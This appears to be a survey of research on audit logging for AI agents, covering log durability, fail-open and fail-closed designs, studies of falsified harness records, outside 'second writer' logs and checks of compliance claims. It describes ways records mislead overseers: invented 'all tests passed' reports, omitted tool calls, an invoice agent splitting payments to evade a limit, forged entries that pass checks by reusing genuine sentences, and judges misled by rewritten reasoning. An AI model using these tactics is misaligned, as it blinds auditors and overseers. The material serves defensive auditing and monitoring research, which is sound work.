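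Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, found the opposite pattern with a prototype that writes its records straight to files. On an Apple M4 Pro with four threads, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second, with a median time of 0.14 milliseconds, when it answered without waiting for the disk. When it waited for the disk after each record, it handled about 242 a second, with a median of 16 milliseconds. The prototype does so little other work per record that the disk accounts for nearly all the time. Adding threads made the queue longer but did not raise the rate, which stayed near 243 a second while the median time rose from about 4 milliseconds with one thread to 32 with eight.

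Beshane argues that in any design that sends the answer before writing the record to disk, a crash in between leaves an action without a record, and neither a queue nor cryptography can change that. The prototype therefore returns a signed receipt that shows whether the record was on disk. This is useful because a payment tool could reject any receipt that isn't marked as durable. If a write fails, the prototype stops altogether to avoid leaving a gap. Beshane's benchmark covers one simple policy on one machine and, unlike Shaw's tests, doesn't inject faults under load.

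A log can recover much of the lost speed by letting several waiting records share one disk write. Arslan's log does this and reached 195,393 records a second with 256 programs writing at once. Arslan warns that the figure may be too high, because the test ran in Docker Desktop, whose virtual disk may confirm writes it hasn't made. Shaw's database also ran in Docker Desktop. Killing the database program wouldn't expose this problem, but a power cut might, and Shaw didn't test one.

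The delay also matters less for agents than for most software, because language models are slow. In Arslan's trial with a lending agent, the model took more than a second per application, while Janus took about a tenth of a second.

### Records lost in normal use

A log can lose records even when nothing has crashed. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system that puts a policy gate between an agent and the operating system and writes each ruling and action to a single text file. The file was complete when actions ran one at a time, but it lost 9.66% of the records when two programs wrote at once, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight.

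Jing fixed this by letting only one writer in at a time with a lock and forcing a disk write for each record. The loss fell to zero, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Oathpost's lock is annoying for a busy customer, but these results are a good reason to have one.

Some of the simultaneous writes had also left malformed lines in the file. The software that read the file skipped these lines without warning, so a reviewer would have seen no sign of them. Jing now counts them in a separate check.

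Searching the file also got slower as it grew. The system looks up each approval before acting on it. In a file of 50,000 lines, finding a new approval took 164 milliseconds because the software read the whole file. Reading backward from the end cut this to less than one millisecond, though finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would fill 50,000 lines within a month or two. A speed test on an empty log can therefore underestimate the delay a few months later.

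### Stopping the agent or letting it continue

Arslan gives the main reason to fail closed. If software writes its log alongside the action, the log is most likely to be missing or wrong in the cases that matter, such as when the software crashes between acting and logging, or when hidden instructions in a message take over the agent. Failing open also lets an attacker simply disable the log and then act.

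The main argument against failing closed is that a logging fault can then stop the business. When Xu made evidence writes fail in 100 trials, the strictest version left 75 actions unresolved. It also ran at about one-seventh the speed of the fail-open version. A version that refused unauthorized actions but kept no durable records was as fast as fail-open, and one that added a durable log ran at about half that speed. Xu didn't time the strictest version's parts separately, so it isn't clear which caused the rest of the slowdown. Xu calls the choice between stopping and proceeding "a policy decision" that the software should make explicit.

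Xu's test also shows that failing closed prevents unrecorded payments only if the software writes the record before it sends the payment. The software in the test writes its sealed evidence after it sends the action, so an unresolved payment may already have gone out.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that fails open. Developers can use it to replay and compare agent runs, and one of its design rules is "Capture never blocks the workload". If the recorder can't save an entry, the agent continues, and the recorder counts the missing entry in a file under the same seal. This is reasonable for a tool that only observes, because it would otherwise add a new way for the agent to fail. An earlier version did interfere with the agent's output by holding back streamed replies until they were complete so that it could measure their size.

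A reviewer can tell from the count that entries are missing, but not what they contained. NovaFabric has an optional strict mode, but it only rejects overlapping recordings, so it wouldn't stop a payment if recording it had failed.

Open Policy Agent, the policy engine inside Oathpost, has its own log, which also puts availability first. Oathpost doesn't rely on this log and keeps its own chain. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, the engine sends records to a server in batches, retries any batch the server rejects, and drops records above a rate limit the company can set. The aim is to save memory and network traffic and avoid overwhelming the server. Shaw notes that the engine also drops the oldest records when its memory buffer is full. Losing records may be acceptable for routine checks of who can open which page, but such a log shouldn't be the only record of payments.

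Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* describes two options for an enterprise version of the engine. A company can buffer records on disk, or keep them in memory and have the engine slow down incoming requests when the buffer is full. Records in memory would still be lost in a crash.

Letting actions proceed when logging fails, known as failing open, is hard to defend if the system doesn't count the records it loses. Shaw cites a company gateway for language-model traffic whose first audit queue silently lost data in production. Some individual IETF drafts require a durable record before an action can proceed, while in another, C. P. Liu and Y. Ni recommend that components that only observe generally fail open.

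Tracekit, a logging system by B. Ghosh, sets the fail mode separately for each class of tool, according to Shaw. If the component that signs records is unreachable, Tracekit blocks tools in the closed class but lets tools in the open class keep running, and the signer adds a signed gap record later. Ghosh killed the system 30 times in each of its modes without losing a record, but acknowledges that such a test can't reveal losses from delayed disk writes.

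Choosing whether to fail open or closed by type of tool looks best for most companies, because the harm from stopping depends on the action. The wholesaler could fail closed for payments and changes to bank details, since an invoice can usually wait an hour. Reading email could fail open, but if a payment later looks careless, a reviewer may need the missing record of what the agent had read. The payment's own record should therefore identify those emails, so that this evidence survives an outage in the email log.

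## An experiment on who can check an agent's record

A log that never loses a record can still be false, because the harness that writes it can leave things out or make things up. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether anyone who wasn't present at a run could detect this. The title refers to the legal rule that restricts using an out-of-court statement to prove that what it says is true. The researchers registered their design before the first run and made 59 predictions about later experiments, of which 45 held as written.

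### Sixteen frameworks without an outside check

The study starts with the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Sonnet 5 searched each one for a log that an outsider could check against something the framework hadn't written itself. The model had to quote the file and line behind every score, and each final score was the majority result of three separate readings. None of the frameworks had such a log. Three had a partial version, an append-only audit log that a reader can't verify independently, and the other thirteen had neither.

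This standard is demanding, since a framework that only sealed its own log would fail it. But most of the frameworks fell well short of even that. On a finer scale, fourteen of the sixteen got the lowest score, which means they either keep no lasting record of a session or rewrite or delete it in normal use.

The result comes almost entirely from models reading code. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the scoring and also found no framework with a full version. Two people rechecked 33 scores, but only for other properties of the frameworks. They agreed with 26, just under the researchers' 80% target. The survey also leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

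### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records

SWE-agent, a research harness for fixing software bugs, saves a file that appears to hold the whole run, but the file can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with it. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent 28 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared each file with a separate recording of what the model had sent. The files were missing 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, spread over 19 runs. The model had sent 21 of the missing calls together with other calls, which SWE-agent doesn't accept, and 14 with an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The harness refused these 35 calls and sent the model an error message, but saved neither the calls nor the refusals. The other two omissions are unexplained.

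The gap matters even though the refused calls never ran, because it can hide how an agent got around a limit. Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent tried three times to pay Müller 4,000 euros, the harness refused each time because of the 3,000 euro limit, and the agent then made two payments of 2,000 euros. A log without the refusals would show only two ordinary payments.

How much is missing from the record depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 5, four of 28 SWE-agent records had a misleading gap or a mislabeled entry, compared with twelve of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company could switch models and get a less complete log without changing its logging software.

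### A valid seal on a false record

To test deliberate falsification, the researchers modified aider, another coding harness, to write a false record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a closing paragraph that the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The researchers also computed a hash chain over each record. All 28 chains verified, because the records were false when written and nobody changed them afterward.

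Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder caught every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests, but they explicitly exclude completeness from its goals, so the lack of it isn't a flaw in the hash chain. Like Schneier and Kelsey, they also don't vouch for entries written after an attacker takes over the machine. A buyer who sees "100% tamper detection" could easily miss both exclusions.

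### What readers noticed

A careful reader might still catch a false record by noticing something in it that doesn't make sense. To test this, Dai and colleagues had five coding harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) attempt fourteen bug-fixing tasks twice each, for 140 runs of up to seven minutes. Eight tasks recreate faults from real incidents, such as a "dry run" option that writes data when it should change nothing. The other six come from a public benchmark. All of these primary runs used Claude Sonnet 5.

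Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then examined the records. Each model received the harness's record and two files that the researchers had added, one with the output of the failing test before the run and one with the final changes to the code. The model had to list the agent's steps, name the fault and quote evidence for its answers.

The examiners named the right fault in 74% to 91% of runs, according to the majority of three grading models. They did so in 3% to 17% of runs when they had only the final code, so the record clearly helps with diagnosis. The exact level is less certain, because Gemini scored only 49% and DeepSeek 59% under the strictest grader, and the researchers chose the majority rule after seeing the grades.

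The evidence behind these answers was much weaker. Only 16% to 22% of the examiners' quotations came from text that the harness hadn't written, all of it in the two added files. The harness was the only source for everything between the failing test and the final code. The examiners also overrated their evidence. Gemini labeled 96% of its quotations as resting on more than the agent's own word, but only 41% did under the study's scoring rules. The typical list of steps covered only 33% to 40% of the main actions in a run, less than the researchers had predicted.

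Next, the researchers edited copies of 115 records. They deleted a message in 46 copies, changed one in 28 and added an invented one in 41. An examiner saw the edited copy and the original in separate sessions and decided each time whether someone had altered the record. Twenty volunteers did the same task, and three of them judged each copy.

| Reader | Faults named correctly | Altered copies flagged | Untouched copies flagged | Deletions noticed | Alarms that would be right if 1% of records were altered |
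|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 39% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 22% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% | 83% | 2% |
| Human volunteers | 79% | 37% | 10% | 35% | 4% |

(The last column follows from the rates for altered and untouched copies. The volunteers' 79% comes from a separate group of five people who read 14 runs.)

Gemini's 85% detection rate is less impressive because it also flagged 42% of the untouched copies. This was partly because the researchers had replaced repeated text in the files with placeholders. These are especially common in SWE-agent's records, and Gemini flagged 18 of the 20 untouched SWE-agent copies. Claude raised far fewer false alarms, but its alarms would still be hard to use. If a company had 10,000 records and 100 had been altered, Claude would flag about 565 records, of which 49 would be altered, and miss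 the other 51 altered records.

Every model flagged altered copies more often than untouched ones, although the researchers had predicted that examiners would do no better than chance. The researchers had refined the edits until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, could no longer reliably pick the altered one. A careful forger could still do better, because some edits changed a test's verdict but left the details of the error in place.

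Claude's answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked what had happened in the 14 aider runs with the invented closing paragraph, Claude quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report every time. When they asked whether the record was a faithful account, it picked out the paragraph every time, because the record contained no output from the testing the paragraph described. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference either. Asking about faithfulness didn't help with the missing replies. Claude called seven of the 14 records with missing replies unfaithful, but also five of 13 honest ones. A missing message may leave no unsupported claim for Claude to notice.

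Model reviewers can also be misled outside coding. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine models as judges of 800 runs in which agents used websites for tasks such as booking and shopping. The researchers rewrote only the agent's reasoning and left the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one run, the agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. After the researchers rewrote its reasoning to claim that it had selected the right date, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success, even though the wrong click was still in the record.

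Invented progress of this kind added 27 percentage points to the share of failed runs that GPT-4o judged successful. A warning not to trust the reasoning reduced the increase to 18 points. These are older models, and newer ones may be misled less easily. Still, the result is a good reason to label an agent's reasoning as its own account wherever a log includes it.

### A log kept outside the harness

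Because neither the seal nor the readers reliably exposed a false record, Dai and colleagues added a program outside the harness that keeps its own log of the same run. Every harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so the program records both. A proxy between the harness and the model logs each request and reply. The program also logs every process that starts and every file that changes on the machine where the agent works.

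These entries go into a hash-chained database table that allows new rows but not changes to old ones, and a public service timestamps the latest hash. The program also copies the harness's record as it grows, so any later edit to that record shows up directly.

Two checks then compare the outside log with the harness's record, message by message. The first searches the harness's record for each model reply, tool argument and tool output in the outside log. Any that are missing from the record are omissions. The second searches the outside log for each message in the harness's record. Any without a match are invented or altered. Both checks look for matching text, so nobody has to judge whether a message sounds plausible.

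Suppose the invoice agent's model replied that Müller's payment should be held because of the new bank account, and the harness left that reply out of its record. The check for omissions would report the missing reply. If the harness instead added a tool result in which a manager approved the payment, the reverse check would report the addition, because the model never received that result.

Each harness has its own file format, so each needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for splitting the record into messages. Most also need exceptions for text that the harness legitimately writes or changes. For a fair test, researchers have to set these rules and exceptions in advance, since otherwise they can keep adding exceptions until the false alarms disappear.

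| Test | False records found | Untouched records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider modified to write false records | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Edited copies of the primary runs | 98 of 115 | Not a fair measure, because the checks could use the originals |
| Edited records from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exceptions named in advance |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
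| Cline and opencode with GPT-5.5, under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The result of 109 out of 115 is good evidence about detection, because the researchers ran the checks on one copy at a time, as an auditor would, and hadn't developed the rules on those records. It is poor evidence about false alarms, because they added some of the exceptions after reading the records. Without those exceptions, the reverse check would have flagged 37 of the 115 untouched records.

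The GPT-5.5 runs avoid this problem because the researchers committed every rule and exception before the first run. The reverse check then flagged none of the 84 untouched records. The other check reported missing messages in 15 of them, but SWE-agent really had omitted those messages. With only 84 records, the reverse check's false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. When the researchers compared untouched records with the outside log of a different task's run, the reverse check flagged every one, so the rules weren't simply too lenient.

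The result for cline and opencode depends on a correction. The preregistered script couldn't properly read opencode's exported database and found only three of eight deletions. The researchers later decoded the export and found all eight. Without that correction, the count would be 47 of 56.

They also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exceptions and the outside log, and asked it to slip an invented entry into each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, because the check tested only whether the words had ever passed between harness and model. A one-line fix caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged two of 21 untouched cline records. Reused sentences would probably be a bigger problem for invoices than for code. If one run covers fifty invoices, a genuine "matches the purchase order" for one invoice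 could allow a false one for another to pass the check.

A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in its record. To test this, the researchers changed failed test results into passes before they reached either the model or mini-swe-agent's record, so the proxy logged the false passes too. But the outside log also held the exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, and it raised no alarm in 14 normal runs.

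In two of the 14 modified runs, the agent never fixed the fault. Claude judged both correctly from the harness's record alone, but got both wrong when it also had the outside log, which seemed to confirm the false pass. Two runs prove little, but the outside log also helped examiners little in the primary runs. They named faults about as often with it as without it, and the share of their quotations that rested on more than the agent's word rose by five percentage points for Claude and fell slightly for the others. The benefit comes from running the comparison rather than from giving examiners the extra log.

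### An untrustworthy second writer

The study assumes that the company running the harness can be trusted but the harness itself may not be. This suits a company that wants to check software it bought, but not an auditor who suspects the wholesaler, because the wholesaler would run the harness, the proxy and the outside log, and the owner of a database can remove the lock on its old rows. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes a monitoring system for agents, warns that separate sources aren't necessarily independent. It acknowledges that its own system can't give meaningful assurance if one adversary controls the agent's process, every view of it and the baseline of expected behavior.

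The model's provider has its own copy of the traffic, which the wholesaler can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and each one matched the outside log byte for byte. An auditor could use such copies to catch a company that had rewritten its log. However, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls by cline and opencode, which stream their requests. The researchers collected the copies from the 84 runs within 24 hours, and such copies may no longer exist when an auditor asks for them months later. The copies cover only the conversation with the model, so they can't confirm an exit code or a payment. If the provider also makes the harness, its copy isn't independent evidence.

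The second writer also has to be out of the harness's reach. In the 140 primary runs, the harness could have written to the outside log or bypassed the proxy, but did neither. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the two logging programs separate database accounts and blocked every network route except the proxy.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a stronger arrangement. It places witnesses at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each witness keeps its signing key in a protected part of the processor and numbers its entries. This should make forgery harder for the company as well, but the numbering has the same limit as in Emirdag's draft, because an action that never reaches a witness leaves no gap.

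### Events that neither party sees

Some alterations can escape detection even with a second writer. The output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model, so the outside log holds only the exit code. One of the two alterations missed in the 84-run test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in such an output. The reverse check also skips prompts written by the harness, so a forger could put false text there.

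Sometimes an action is missing from every log. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows that an auditor may still be able to estimate how many actions are missing by using capture-recapture, a method also used to count wild animals. It relies on the overlap between incomplete lists.

Suppose the invoice agent changes suppliers' details in a database. The agent's log and the final state of the database both show 60 changes. Another 15 appear only in the log, because later changes overwrote them, and 20 appear only in the database, because the log lost them. If the log and the database miss changes independently of each other, then:

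`missing from both ≈ (only in log × only in database) / in both = 15 × 20 / 60 = 5`

The two sources show 95 different changes, so the estimated total is 100.

Theodoro tested a version of this by replaying recorded agent sessions and killing the programs that forward log entries. On average, 6.8% of actions reached no log. The method's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, most apparently because the laptop had gone to sleep or was low on battery. If those count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, which is too close to the 90% target to show that the method met it.

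The method depends heavily on having evidence of a different kind from the software logs. With only the two logs, which failed together, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show, the interval contained the true number 19% of the time. In another test, an agent ran 86% of its actions through scripts that the logs recorded as single calls, and the interval contained the true number 76% of the time.

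An auditor therefore has to study how the logs work before relying on the estimate. The estimate also doesn't identify the missing actions, so "about five changes are missing" is a reason to investigate but not evidence against any particular change.

### Cost and work other than coding

Running a second writer adds fairly little overhead. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The outside log needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the harness's own records, but it took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the program saved each version. Upkeep and privacy are probably larger drawbacks. Someone has to update the splitting rule whenever a harness changes its format, and the outside log has the same privacy problem as any record of full conversations.

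The study covers only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, run by one operator. The proxy should also work for an invoice agent, since that agent has to call a model too. The second writer's other half, which watches processes and files on one machine, will be harder to transfer because it benefits from tests that end in a clear pass or fail, and an invoice agent acts by sending requests to a bank or an email host. The closest equivalent to a test's exit code is the bank's own record of the payment.

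Matching the bank's records to the agent's log can also go wrong. Theodoro's simulations used back-office and infrastructure tasks, which are closer to the wholesaler's work. When the software matched records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier, the interval contained the true number 89% of the time for back-office tasks and only 40% for infrastructure tasks. Two payments of 500 euros to Müller on the same day would cause this confusion. The unique payment number that guards against paying twice would also prevent it, as long as the model can't change the number and the bank's statement includes it.

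## Checking one compliance claim against the records

A second writer gives an auditor two accounts of what an agent did, but a compliance review also needs a claim precise enough to compare with them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, an October 2026 chapter by Yue Zhao and colleagues, works out what an auditor would need to check a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The firm, its emails and its logs are invented for teaching, and nobody ran an agent, so the chapter's example provides no measurements. It explains why only some records can settle a claim.

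### Rewriting the claim

The firm's agent reads and summarizes a folder of documents and emails documents to people outside the firm. The statement doesn't specify what counts as approval, which months it covers or which logs would prove it. If the auditor didn't settle these questions before reading the logs, the firm could answer each one in its own favor, for example by counting a click in a chat window as approval.

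Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when it specifies four things in advance and the auditor can obtain the records. In this case the approvals are grants, permissions that the firm's authorization server issues and logs.

| What the claim must fix | The firm's claim about March |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
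| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | When the claim counts as supported, contradicted or undecidable |

The new claim is narrower than the original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential document into the body of an email without violating P-7. It also lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A customer who read only the original statement would probably expect more than the new claim covers, so the firm should publish the narrower claim.

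Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 public claims about AI models from 12 developers and found that only 21% could be verified directly from the information released with them.

### Three possible verdicts

The records contradict the March claim if they establish that the agent sent even one email that violated P-7. They support it if they show that the auditor has every email the claim covers and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

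A violation of P-7 usually means that no one issued a grant. If the grant log shows no grant, that proves a violation only if the log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued one. That period may start well before March, because people can approve batches in advance and the claim sets no maximum age for a grant. A maximum age, such as seven days, would limit how far back the auditor has to look.

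### Five states of the evidence

An auditor who has only the agent's configuration can see that the agent is allowed to email any address, although its task involves just one outside lawyer, and that the firm has set up an approval step. But the configuration doesn't record sent emails, so the auditor can't determine from it whether the claim about March is true.

With all three logs, the auditor can check individual emails. The first, tx-19, dates from 4 March. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that user Alvarez had approved a grant for a certain recipient and attachment. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14 with the same grant, recipient and hash. The gateway logged the delivery one second later, with a matching hash that it had computed itself. This email complied with P-7, but the auditor has to match every other delivery too before the March claim is supported.

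Email tx-23 went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from Alvarez in the chat interface but no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant time, contains no grant covering it. This one email contradicts the March claim, even if Alvarez wanted to send it. The gateway could have prevented the violation by checking for a grant before delivery.

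The agent's entry for tx-31 also lacks a grant, and it lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be wrong. The auditor should report the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

In the last state, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypasses the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for this email either. But the claim covers only emails the agent sent, so the verdict is undecidable until another record shows who sent it. If the gateway recorded which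 program submitted each email, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent this one.

These undecidable verdicts give firms an incentive to keep poor records. A firm that loses logs or lets its staff share the agent's account can end up with "undecidable" when better records would have led to "contradicted". Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty. A customer could settle this by contract, for example by treating any email still undecidable after 30 days as a violation.

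### A click and a grant

The verdict on tx-23 depends on the difference between a click in the agent's interface and a grant from the authorization server. The agent's own software requests and records the click. If that software is faulty or compromised, it could record a click that nobody made, or show Alvarez one recipient and send the email to another.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an authorization server, rather than the agent, can handle a user's approval. The draft uses OAuth, the standard behind many of the screens where users approve an app's access to their accounts. The agent sends the user to the server to sign in and approve the request, so it never handles the user's password. The server then gives the agent a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token after proving its own identity. Under the draft,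 a confirmation in the agent's interface isn't authorization by itself, and the software has to bind it to a grant from the server.

The server can also send an approval request to an app on the user's phone. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol for this doesn't fit well when the agent needs approval in the middle of a task, so that part needs more design work.

The details in the grant matter as much as who issues it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request. The paper argues for checking authority at each tool call, partly because an email the agent reads may contain an attacker's instructions. P-7 limits the damage from such an attack. If a message tricked the agent into emailing an approved file to a new address,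 the existing grant wouldn't cover sending it there.

Zhao and colleagues accept a grant that covers a limited batch of emails, because someone who has to approve each email separately all day may start clicking without reading. An auditor can still check such a grant.

The case doesn't cover one weakness in the grant. Nobody can recognize a document from its hash, so Alvarez has to rely on a preview. If the agent's interface supplies the preview, it could show one document while the agent requests a grant for another. It would be safer for the authorization server to display the file.

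An IETF working group has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, now known as AIMS. This gives it more standing than Sharif's Agent Audit Trail, though neither is binding. AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records with seven kinds of information, including the agent's identifier, the person it acted for, the tool, and the requested action with the authorization decision. The recipient and the attachment's hash aren't on the list, so a firm could log everything the draft requires and still be unable to check P-7. The draft also leaves each organization to set its own policy and compliance criteria.

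### Two histories with the same log

The fourth email illustrates a general limit that Zhao and colleagues prove. Consider two possible histories of March:

- The agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. The claim is true.
- The agent sends emails a, b and c. Email c has no grant, and the agent leaves it out of its log. The claim is false.

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which lists a and b in both histories. The proof then takes four steps:

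1. The decision rule uses only the records, so it gives the same verdict for both histories.
2. That verdict can't be "supported", because the claim is false in the second history.
3. It can't be "contradicted", because the claim is true in the first.
4. A sound rule never returns either verdict wrongly, so it has to return "undecidable" in both.

The argument holds however the rule works. Even a more careful auditor or a better AI model could only guess which history was real.

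The gateway's log resolves the uncertainty because it lists email c only in the second history. If the gateway also identifies the agent as the sender, and a complete grant log has no grant for c, the records contradict the claim.

### Conditions for support

The first of three conditions that follow from this argument is coverage. If the agent can always send an unapproved email without logging it or changing any independent record, the auditor can't tell a history in which the claim is true from the same history with that email added, and can never call the claim supported. So the auditor needs evidence that would expose any violating email, such as the log of a gateway that all external mail has to pass through. If the agent can also use a webmail site in a browser, it can avoid the gateway, so the gateway's log alone wouldn't be enough.

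The authorization condition has a similar proof. If only the agent records approvals, a history in which Alvarez approved every email produces the same records as one in which the agent logged a click for an email Alvarez never approved. If the server logs the approval but not the recipient, the records are also the same when Alvarez approved a different recipient. An independent record therefore has to show the approval together with every value that the policy requires a person to approve.

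The third condition is to establish completeness separately from integrity, because the agent's log passes verification in both histories, as the false records did in Dai and colleagues' tests.

The claim is easier to contradict than to support, because a single unapproved email contradicts it. The three conditions are necessary for support but don't guarantee it.

The proofs also rest on assumptions that may not hold in practice, including that the independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them and that the audited party can't alter or forge their records. In this case, other teams in the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server. That may be independent enough for an internal auditor checking the agent's team. But a customer who distrusts the whole firm has to treat all three logs as the firm's own account, and the coverage argument then rules out "supported".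 That customer would need an outside record, perhaps from a separate company that delivers the firm's mail.

The model also assumes that an approval made from a signed-in account comes from the account's holder. Someone else could give that approval using a shared password or a stolen session.

The last assumption is that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. For tx-23, the gateway shows only an account that people may also use, so the only evidence that the agent sent the email is the agent's own entry. If the audited party could have invented that entry, tx-23 would no longer contradict the claim.

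### What financial auditing lends to the method

Zhao and colleagues adapted their four elements from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks a statement against set criteria. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for such engagements other than audits of past financial statements. Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner must check whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. For the March claim, the criteria come from P-7 and the evidence comes from the three logs.

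Under the previous standard, practitioners only had to consider these preconditions, according to *Proposed SAAEPS 1* from IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator. The revised standard expanded them and made them mandatory for reports dated on or after 15 December 2015.

The other borrowed idea is the distinction between occurrence and completeness. ACCA, an accountancy body, lists both among the assertions in the auditing standard ISA 315. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions took place. The auditor tests it by looking up each email from the agent's log in the gateway's log. To test completeness, the auditor looks up each email from the gateway's log in the agent's log, and so finds the fourth email.

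The method leaves out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence. Omitting sampling is the least serious, because a program can check every email. Omitting materiality, which is whether an error is large enough to matter, is more serious, because one unapproved email in 10,000 contradicts the claim just as 5,000 would. A firm could instead claim that at least 99.9% of the emails complied, as long as it set that figure before anyone read the logs.

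The method is still untested. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing it by planting known violations in complete logs, deleting fields or whole logs, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Five dimensions of auditability

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same research group, divides what a record needs for an audit of individual actions into five dimensions.

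| Dimension | The auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary fields in each entry |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases recorded, such as retries and approvals, and how much of the run is missing |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of policies the record can decide, and the delay before a violation becomes detectable |
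| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions traceable all the way back to whoever started the task |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | A four-level scale (no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed), and the time needed to verify the record |

Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent took ten relevant actions and the log contains nine of them. The log's coverage is 90%. If each entry has three of the five fields needed to reconstruct the action, the log's fidelity is 60%. Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when the main measures reach thresholds the organization sets, but they give no guidance on choosing those thresholds.

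These percentages are useful for comparing logging systems but less useful for checking a claim about every email, because a log with 99.9% coverage can still omit the one email that violated the policy. The integrity scale also puts signatures at the top and has no level for a checkpoint held by another party, so a log that its owner can rewrite and re-sign could get the highest score.

Nian and colleagues also prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can determine compliance from the record, however many events it holds. Under P-7, if a log omitted recipients, nobody could use it to determine whether any email complied.

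### The measurements behind the five dimensions

The measurements in *Auditable Agents* come from three tools, all built by members of the research group. The first, Agent Audit, scans source code for security flaws. It reported 617 findings in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model.

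The scan measured security, not the quality of the logs. Nian and colleagues argue that systems with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible. Some of the findings may be false positives, since only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those reflected deliberate design choices in OpenClaw, so the rate may be different for the six projects.

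The second tool, Aegis, checks tool calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained records. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. The breakdown of this delay doesn't include waiting for a record to reach the disk, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 13 milliseconds per record in Shaw's tests.

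The third tool is for cases where the logs are gone. It hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so an auditor with the right keys can later work out which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a separate test with all agent identifiers removed, it identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for other methods. That accuracy may give an investigator a lead, but it is far too low for assigning blame. The tool also can't check policies or repair altered records.

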